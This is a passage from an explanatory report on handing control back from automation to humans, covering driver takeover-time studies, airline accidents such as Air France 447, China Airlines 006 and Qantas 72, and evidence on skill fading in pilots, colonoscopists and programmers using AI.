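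The published averages are of some use for this purpose, because groups with a higher mean usually have a wider spread. But they leave out the drivers who never responded, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extremes such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish a safe time budget. Dropping everyone slower than five seconds from the assumed distribution would lower its mean from 2.72 to about 2.4 seconds, so the missing drivers can explain a little of the difference between short and long budgets, but probably not most of it.

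### Matching the time to the driver

Takeover times vary so much that a car might do better to adjust the warning to the driver and the traffic, as Liang and colleagues propose in their review. They define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a *takeover buffer*, the time left for steering or braking once the driver has control. The budgets recommended in the experiments they reviewed ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these allowed about 2.7 seconds for the takeover and 6 for the buffer, so drivers need most of the time after they first touch the controls.

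They also think a time budget can be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. Their proposed curve is an inverted U, in which takeovers first improve with more time and then gradually get worse, but it is a hypothesis that still needs measuring.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the best buffer, meaning the time a driver has left after taking over. In a simulator, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The takeovers varied in the amount of traffic and in the difficulty of a memory task that the drivers did beforehand. Nobody crashed. Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds generally kept a larger margin, braked more gently and felt safer than those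 with less.

But the time budget was always seven seconds, so a driver with six seconds left was one who took over in one second. Quick drivers may also be skilled drivers, or may have had an easier road that time. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the benefit of extra time. It also can't show that long budgets do harm, because it didn't test any.

The drivers also said how much time they would have liked, which was generally more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues turned their answers into a rule: add 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.3 seconds if it is more. For a predicted time of 2.72 seconds, this gives about nine seconds, or 330 metres at 130 km/h. The total drops awkwardly just above the three-second threshold, so a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35, but one predicted to need 3.1 gets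 only 8.4. The rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% lower, but none of the drivers tried it.

An adaptive budget also requires the car to predict the driver's takeover time and to detect the problem early enough. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not meant for sudden events, such as another car cutting in. When there is time, the car could warn the driver twice, first to get ready and then to act. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) considers using a scent as the first warning, but cautions that drivers would have to learn what it meant beforehand.

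### After the first touch of the controls

A driver can take over quickly and still drive less well. In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), a follow-up to their first experiment, Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 drivers in four non-emergency takeovers. Most of the drivers wrote an email, read the news or watched a video while the car drove, and a control group of 11 had no other task. The tasks made no difference to how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, and little if any to how soon they steered or braked. But after taking over, drivers who had been reading or watching strayed about 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane.

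That error is small relative to the width of a motorway lane, and the control group was also small. The result matters mainly for method, because researchers who measured only takeover time would have concluded that reading and watching videos were harmless.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses 16,446 clips of takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 people using Level 2 systems. The clips come from cars with openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, the factory system was driving and openpilot's equipment only recorded data. Wang and Zhou set aside cases where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed 6,206 others.

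In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, typically by only 0.08 seconds. The driver's action came first mostly because pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so the order is not good evidence of foresight.

The more important result is about *time-to-collision*, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before it.

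After a driver starts braking, the car takes time to stop closing on the one in front. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and shrinking at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is three seconds. If the car in front holds its speed, the driver has to brake at more than 10²/30 = 3.3 metres per second squared, about a third of the deceleration in an emergency stop, before the time-to-collision starts to rise. With gentler braking, it keeps falling for a while even though the driver is doing the right thing. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the cases in which the gap was closing took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five.

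They also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous-looking takeovers. In 323 of these the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those the time-to-collision then fell below two seconds. In 97 cases, for reasons that aren't clear from the recordings, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently.

These drivers did better than one might expect from the crash reports, but the data can't show how reliable Level 2 drivers are. Every clip contains a takeover, so the data leave out drivers who should have taken over and didn't. The video shows the road but not the driver. People who install such equipment are probably more interested in driver assistance than most. There is also no comparison with people driving by hand in the same situation.

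### With and without a request

In an emergency, most Level 2 drivers get a takeover request very late or not at all, whereas a Level 3 driver should get one in good time. Pipkorn's thesis compares two test-track experiments that differ in this way, both with Volvo employees and the hidden driver in the back seat.

In one experiment, which used a rubbish bag and an inflatable car as obstacles, 21 of 76 supervising drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. In the other, 17 drivers played a game on a tablet with their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. The car prompted them to take over five to six seconds before the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed roadworks marked out with cones. Each driver went through the roadworks three times, once after driving by hand, once after a short period of automation and once after a longer period of under 15 minutes.

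| | Supervised, no request | Unsupervised, with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 76 | 17 |
| Before the event | Supervising the car | Playing a game |
| Obstacle | Rubbish bag or inflatable car | Cones at roadworks |
| Collisions | 21 | None |

All 17 drivers took over in time and steered through the cones about as well as they had when driving by hand. So people who had been playing a game did better than people who had been watching the road. The most likely reason is that the game players knew from the takeover request that the car was about to stop driving, while many of the supervising drivers were waiting for the car to act.

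The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the request, because the roadworks were less dangerous than an object in the lane and the drivers had already been through them twice before their last run. The group also had only 17 drivers, so even if the true collision rate were 16%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 21 in 76, but the easier event might explain much of it. A proper test would use the same obstacle for both groups, which Pipkorn lists as future work.

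Several earlier simulator studies found that people drive worse just after automation, but Pipkorn also points out that those studies typically issued the takeover request at the moment the hazard appeared. Drivers coming out of automation first had to take hold of the wheel, while drivers in the manual group could steer at once, so the automation group had to swerve later and harder. Some of the difference may come from having less time rather than from being out of the loop. When the Volvo gave people time to get ready before the hazard appeared, most of the difference disappeared.

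This is somewhat encouraging for Level 3. Takeovers are slower there than at Level 2, by about half a second in Zhang and colleagues' model, probably because drivers have more time and are busy with other things. The Volvo results suggest that this delay need not matter if the request comes early enough, but the car has to detect the problem in time. Giving ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h means recognising the problem 360 metres away, unless a map or traffic report has already revealed it. Pipkorn notes that the UN's draft rules for Level 3 assumed that cars could give that much warning.

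A supervising driver can also catch an obstacle the car misses, as 55 of the 76 drivers in the Volvo experiment did, while a Level 3 driver may be absorbed in a game. The choice between the levels depends partly on how often a Level 3 car misses something a supervising driver would have caught, which neither experiment measured.

### What fleet records could settle

Experiments are too small to measure the slowest takeovers. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 ends badly, researchers would need about 3,000 requests without a failure. For one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. The studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis had 4,556 participants in total. Manufacturers could collect enough data from cars on the road if they recorded every takeover request, its cause, whether the driver responded, the driver's first look and first action, and how close the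 car then came to a collision.

Data on unanswered takeover requests would be the most informative. Under the spread assumed above, about one driver in 370 would need more than ten seconds to take over. If the real rate is that high, Level 3 cars will regularly have to stop by themselves, and their safety will depend a good deal on where they stop. If it is closer to one in 100,000, drivers are a dependable fallback for problems the car detects.

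Manufacturers could also use their fleets to test whether a time budget can be too long. Many takeover requests are predictable, such as those before a motorway exit, so a manufacturer could safely assign drivers at random to get 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Comparing how smoothly each group drove afterwards, and how many ignored the request, would show whether the inverted U exists. The same owners also drive by hand through roadworks and exits, and those drives would provide the manual baseline that Wang and Zhou's clips lack.

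## What pilots do when the autopilot hands back control

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and they usually have more time than drivers when the automation stops working. Even so, crews have lost control of airliners that could still fly. In the best-known case, two copilots took over immediately when the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft was stalling within about a minute.

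### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The main account of the accident is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the one monitoring was 37 and had 6,547.

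Over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
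| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11°. |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than at the start. |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot flying sets full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| About 1 min | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, having started at 35,000. |
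| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot takes the controls. The first takes them back almost immediately. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The stall warning stops, and the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 min 15 s | The copilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return and the stall warning sounds again. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The takeover was about as fast as it could be, but its quality was terrible. Climbing was dangerous because an aircraft without spare thrust loses speed as it gains height. Suppose it is flying at 240 metres per second and climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) on its momentum alone. Its speed falls to √(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 914), or about 199 metres per second. Lift varies with the square of speed, so the wings produce nearly a third less at the same angle to the airflow, and the thinner air reduces lift further. To hold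 its height, the aircraft must increase that angle, which brings it closer to a stall. Flight 447 was in a worse position because its engines were producing less thrust than level flight required.

The BEA attributes part of the crew's behaviour to surprise. It says the two copilots cooperated willingly but chaotically, and soon no longer understood the situation. They correctly noticed that the airspeed readings were gone, but never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The copilot flying was moving the sidestick almost from stop to stop to keep the wings level.

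Training had not prepared the two pilots for this. Both had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator during the previous training season, but they knew it was coming. They had practised stalls only with warning, at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is wider. Airline pilots had almost no opportunity to fly by hand at cruising height. The two pilots' classroom theory gave as much weight to the danger of flying too fast as to the danger of stalling, which may be why the copilot at the controls said he had the impression "we have speed" and pulled the thrust back to idle during a stall.

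The displays probably misled him too. The *flight director* is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, but later came back and seem to have indicated a nose-up angle of about 12.5°. The procedure is to switch them off, but neither copilot did. The stall warning was even more confusing, because it stopped when the speed readings became invalid. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

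Crew coordination also broke down. The captain had left without formally naming a deputy, and the role fell by implication to the less experienced copilot. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, with some effect, but was busy calling the captain when the stall warning returned. Control changed hands twice in a few seconds without either copilot announcing it. When the captain came back, the two said they had tried everything, and he would have had to question them to learn how the problem had started.

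The BEA doesn't rank these factors, and it inferred much of what it writes about the copilots' thinking. The recorder didn't store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the copilot who was flying.

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found that they had been imprudent but saw no certain causal link between their imprudence and the crash. An appeal court retried the case in autumn 2025, convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airways reports that the appeal judges thought earlier action on probe icing and pilot training could have prevented the disaster. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes their finding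 that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible". Newsday reports that both companies said they would appeal.

The court held the companies solely responsible because they sent the copilots up with those probes and that training, but it did not find that the copilots flew well.

### China Airlines 006

Strauch's example of what Bainbridge called camouflage is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP whose autopilot masked a failed engine in February 1985. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes the accident almost second by second.

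The aircraft was heading for Los Angeles with 274 people on board when the outermost engine on the right wing failed to respond to the throttle and later lost all power. A pilot would normally correct the uneven thrust with the rudder, but this autopilot could only turn the control wheel, which rolls the aircraft. The autopilot had to turn the wheel further as the aircraft slowed from about 250 knots to 221.

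| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For nearly three minutes the aircraft flew almost level, and the turned control wheel was the clearest sign that the autopilot was nearing the limit of the correction it could make. The captain didn't usually include the wheel in his instrument scan, and his hands weren't on it. The NTSB argues that if he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make each correction himself and would probably have noticed the growing imbalance.

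In the last 52 seconds before the captain took over, the bank was no longer hidden. It showed on the attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's angle to the horizon and was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB concludes that he was so preoccupied with the falling speed that he stopped looking at anything else.

According to the NTSB, the captain switched off the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster, so this was strictly a takeover rather than a handback. Strauch writes instead that the autopilot disconnected by itself when it reached its limit. The captain took over without knowing what the autopilot had been counteracting. The wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds, then went 59° to the right, further into the roll, before swinging 57° to the left.

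The aircraft rolled almost all the way round, its nose dropped as far as 68° below the horizon, and it fell into cloud. The crew saw the attitude indicators spin and thought the instruments had failed, although all three showed the same thing. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

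The captain had practised engine failures in flight during 11 simulator sessions, but China Airlines' simulator programme, like those of the big US airlines at the time, didn't include recovery from unusual attitudes. It was also after two in the morning in Taipei. The NTSB considered fatigue and boredom but thought distraction and overreliance on the autopilot better explained his actions.

### Qantas 72

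A crew can also get through a confusing handback without ever finding out what caused it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes one such case, on a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board.

The aircraft had three sensor units that each reported the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight computers normally averaged two of the readings. If one of those two suddenly jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless false readings came in bursts 1.2 seconds apart. The computers could then accept a later spike just as the stored value expired. The ATSB knows of no other case in 28 million flight hours in which this flaw made an A330 or A340 dive.

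One unit began sending false data at 12:40 local time, and the autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain took over. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the speed and altitude on his display fluctuated. Two minutes after the first fault, the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and he returned to 37,000 feet after losing 690 feet. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft dived again, less steeply, and he recovered in the same way.

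At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth, an airfield on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

Having other reliable instruments probably helped Captain Sullivan most. Only his own display was malfunctioning, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. The sky was also clear, so he could see what the aircraft was doing. He told AIN (2017), an aviation magazine, that he suddenly found himself looking straight ahead at the Indian Ocean. The natural reaction was to pull up, which was also the correct response.

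Sullivan had also had time to become suspicious. By the first dive he had been flying by hand for most of two minutes, and the second officer was calling the first officer back to the cockpit. Sullivan credits his training as a US Navy fighter pilot for his response when the stick had no effect. In its analysis, quoted on a pilots' forum in *Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, the ATSB called his control movements prompt and of the right size. It credited the crew only partly for how little height the aircraft lost. The fault was also brief, with each command to dive lasting less than two seconds.

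Once the first officer was back, the captain flew, the first officer talked to air traffic control and the airline's engineers, and the second officer dealt with the cabin. The screen that should have shown them what to do scrolled through so many fault messages that they stopped using it. They also thought the flight controls were in a more basic mode than they were. They still landed safely, because they knew which instruments to trust and the aircraft was still controllable.

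Both A330 crews seem to have doubted their stall warnings, the Qantas crew correctly and the Air France crew wrongly. Believing the warning is therefore a poor rule on its own, and so is ignoring it when other things are failing. Pilots need a way to check the warning, such as an independent instrument, and they need to be calm enough to think of using it.

### Surprise in the simulator

The Air France copilots and the China Airlines captain had all practised the failure that they later mishandled. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well such practice carries over to less predictable emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots three standard emergencies in a simulator: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both as they knew it from training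 and in a less predictable form.

The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergency took its familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when they weren't expecting it. Casner and colleagues suspect that routine tests let pilots memorise a response without learning to recognise when it is needed.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise stall recovery in a moving simulator, then recover from one stall they expected and one they didn't. The pilots followed the standard recovery steps less well when the stall surprised them. Faded skill can't explain the difference, because the same pilots faced both stalls and had practised shortly before.

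Both samples were small, but the effect could easily be larger on real flights, where pilots are less prepared for trouble.

More varied training may help. In a later experiment, Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to deal with control problems. One group trained in a predictable order, and the other trained with varied, unpredictable scenarios. The second group did better in a later surprise test. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies.

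These experiments don't separate the effect of automation from the effect of surprise, though people sometimes treat them as evidence about automation. Casner's pilots handled an engine failure worse when they didn't expect it, even on take-off, which crews nearly always fly by hand, so surprise can affect pilots who are actively flying.

### The same failures on other flights

Accident reports leave out the malfunctions that crews routinely deal with, so Air France 447 and China Airlines 006 can't show on their own that automation leaves pilots unable to cope. We also need to know how often crews cope with the same failures, and how well crews do when no autopilot is involved.

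There is some evidence of the first kind for each of the three flights. The engine that failed on the China Airlines 747 had lost thrust on two other flights in the preceding four days, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight. The type of sensor unit that failed on the Qantas A330 had the same fault on two other flights. Neither aircraft dived, but that may have been because of lucky timing of the false readings rather than anything the pilots did.

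The best evidence comes from pitot probe failures. In an interim report of December 2009, French investigators examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Each time, the autopilot disconnected and the crew took over. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, except where crews chose to descend after a stall warning.

Four of these crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the recordings gave little sign that crews had carried out the first steps of the procedure from memory. The crews apparently got through it by leaving the aircraft more or less as it was until the readings came back. On flight 447, the copilot climbed, which used up much of the available time.

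Thirteen successes are encouraging, but they are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if one crew in five lost control, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 13 successes in a row. The successes do show that ordinary crews can survive an unexpected handback at cruising height, with false speeds and alarms.

In December 1974, a crew with less automation took off from New York in a Boeing 727 with its pitot heaters switched off. Ice blocked the probes during the climb, and the airspeed indicators read much too high. The crew pulled the nose up to slow down, mistook the stall warning for the shaking that comes with excessive speed, and stalled. All three people on board died. The accident closely resembles flight 447, although the 727 had none of the A330's computerised flight controls. Automation may still have made things worse over the Atlantic, but pilots could make this mistake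 without it.

### Isolating the effect of the autopilot

A fair test would randomly assign crews to fly by hand or watch the autopilot, then give both groups the same failure. Random assignment would make the groups similar in training and experience. Half the crews in each group would know roughly what was coming, so that researchers could separate the effect of surprise from the effect of having watched rather than flown. The researchers would record each crew's first control movement, how far the aircraft strayed, and whether the crew identified the fault.

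Wickens and Kessel ran a much simpler experiment in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1979). People either steered a moving marker themselves or watched an autopilot do it, and had to notice when the controls began to behave differently. Those steering noticed faster, which supports the NTSB's argument that the China Airlines captain would have felt the problem through the wheel. But the experiment tested only detection, and an airliner's crew has much more to do than steer. That may be why an autopilot helped people in the simulated-cockpit experiments that Bainbridge cited.

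A test of whether being out of the loop makes airline crews worse at handling failures would have to be large. If one in ten crews mishandled a failure when they had been hand-flying, and one in five did when they had been out of the loop, researchers would need about 200 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is ten times as many as in the studies of surprise. Researchers would need fewer crews if they measured how far the aircraft strayed from its intended path, because nearly every crew strays a little and the amount gives more information than a pass or fail.

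Incident reports are inexpensive to collect, but they are poorly suited to studying how pilots respond when the autopilot hands back control. Crews usually file voluntary reports about something that worried them, so a database of these reports doesn't show how many disconnections passed without trouble. Comparing reports from hand-flown and automated flights is also misleading, because crews fly by hand mostly near the ground, where they have less room to recover but are already paying close attention.

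The flight data that airlines routinely record would be more useful, because autopilots disconnect unexpectedly at all stages of a cruise, from a few minutes to many hours after a pilot last flew by hand. Analysts could compare how far the aircraft strayed after short and long gaps, for similar faults, altitudes and weather. They would also have to allow for tiredness, since a pilot who has watched the autopilot for nine hours has also been awake longer.

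## Do skills fade when the machine does the work?

Pilots may lose track of a flight after hours of watching the autopilot, but if they have barely flown by hand for months, they may also be out of practice, which takes much longer to fix. Bainbridge assumed that skills fade without use, but she had little evidence. Researchers have since tested the idea on pilots, and more recently on doctors and programmers who work with AI.

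Researchers have looked at several abilities that may not fade together. A retired surgeon, for example, might still spot a colleague's mistake years after losing the manual skill to operate. *Manual control* means doing the task by hand, such as keeping an aircraft on its approach path. *Diagnosis* means working out what has gone wrong. *Judging work* means deciding whether somebody else's result is right, as a programmer does when reviewing an AI agent's code.

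### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation would move an average trainee down to about the 16th percentile of scores measured just after training.

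Longer gaps in practice generally meant bigger losses, but the losses didn't rise steadily. The average loss was about 1.0 standard deviation for gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 for one to three months and 1.3 for more than a year. The smaller loss at one to three months probably comes from comparing studies of different tasks, since people don't recover a skill by going longer without practice.

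Skill loss was greater for mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than for physical ones (0.75). People retested in a different setting lost more than twice as much as those retested in the same one. Only four results came from a changed setting, but the finding matters for takeovers because real emergencies seldom resemble the training setting.

A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports and covers only skills that involve some movement. Without practice, people took about six and a half months to lose half of the accuracy they had gained in training, and about 13 months to lose half of the speed.

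These rates don't transfer directly to airline pilots. Most of the results Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, where people typically learned a task and then stopped doing it altogether. Pilots have thousands of hours of experience and still do some hand-flying. Practising well beyond mastery seems to protect best against forgetting, although few of the studies measured it.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

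For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft whose computers handle the navigation. They used different amounts of automation to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing.

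The pilots' manual control had held up well. With the autopilot and flight director off, they seldom strayed far from their assigned course, height or speed, although only two of them practised flying that way at work. They did worst with partial automation. When they flew by hand but followed the flight director and left the engines to the autothrottle, they missed 12 of 32 target speeds during the missed approach, compared with 2 of 32 without the flight director.

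Navigation was much weaker. The researchers took away the navigation computer and had the pilots find their way by radio beacons, which none of them did in their normal work. Only one pilot made no errors. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum height. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

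To test diagnosis, Casner and colleagues introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off target or set off the stall warning | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
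| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with a working one. All five pilots who didn't make this comparison for the altimeter left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the group set off the warning at least four times.

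The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. Because the study had so few pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A pilot who is easily distracted might also make more mistakes during the study without having lost any skill.

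A bigger problem is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show that their weak skills were once stronger. Casner and colleagues do cite a 1971 experiment that tested the same people twice. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft barely declined, but their memory for procedures got significantly worse.

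### Recent practice and total experience

Finer measurements do show differences in manual control. For the thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach and a missed approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. None had failed the licence check they had just taken, but examiners rated the handling of 22% of them as merely tolerable.

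Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the differences in steadiness between pilots. Total hours had no measurable relationship with performance. Of about 70 performance measures, 12 had a statistically significant relationship with recent practice, but only six did with career hours of manual flying. Chance alone would produce three or four.

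It isn't clear whether flying by hand keeps pilots skilled or whether skilled pilots fly by hand more, because pilots often decide for themselves when to switch off the autopilot.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared groups of pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. An airline picked the pilots at random and scheduled them for the test, which avoided the usual problem that confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. All had to land using raw instrument data, without the autopilot or flight director.

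| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licence limits | 7 | 2 |

If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap in failures this large about one time in 20. The measurements of how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path are more convincing. The captains strayed more than twice as far on average, a very large effect (*r* = 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically).

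Less practice is only one possible explanation. The captains were 20 years older than the first officers, flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, and had spent their latest simulator sessions mainly on decision-making. The first officers had reportedly practised manual flying in theirs.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, to separate the effect of rank from that of type of flying. Long-haul pilots flew worse, and type of flying predicted performance better than any other factor in the study. Long-haul pilots also have different aircraft and sleep patterns, so less practice may not be the only reason they flew worse. But together with Ebbatson's results, the study is fairly strong evidence that a long career doesn't protect manual skill if the pilot has hardly used it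 recently.

This conflicts with Casner and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because they counted only large errors, such as being more than 10 knots off the target speed, whereas the other researchers measured small ones too. Pilots who are out of practice seem to fly less precisely, but most can still fly.

Pilots' opinions alone can't show whether automation has weakened their manual flying. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought it had. But in *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) tested 30 airline pilots, who rated their skills higher than their performance justified and flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence.

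### Doctors without their AI

The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from before and after its introduction.

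Before doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for this. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, the second period lasted only about three months, and they still did almost half of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. If so, they could recover much faster than someone who has lost a skill.

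The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, although such software raises detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

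The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these were too rare to say much about.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, it compared more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without the software, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. Neither study can settle the question, but the longer one is harder to reconcile with a steady loss of skill.

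### Skills that people never learn

A programmer who always uses an AI agent may never learn to do the work. This is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators. Testing this requires different evidence, because researchers have to study people who are still learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz taken without AI, and they hadn't finished the learning task significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations. The study had only 52 developers, so the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The quiz covered reading and debugging code, skills people also need to review an agent's work.

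Other trials suggest the way people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mostly asked the assistant to explain ideas. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern, in which developers who delegated the work scored lowest. In both trials, people chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may already have been less interested in learning.

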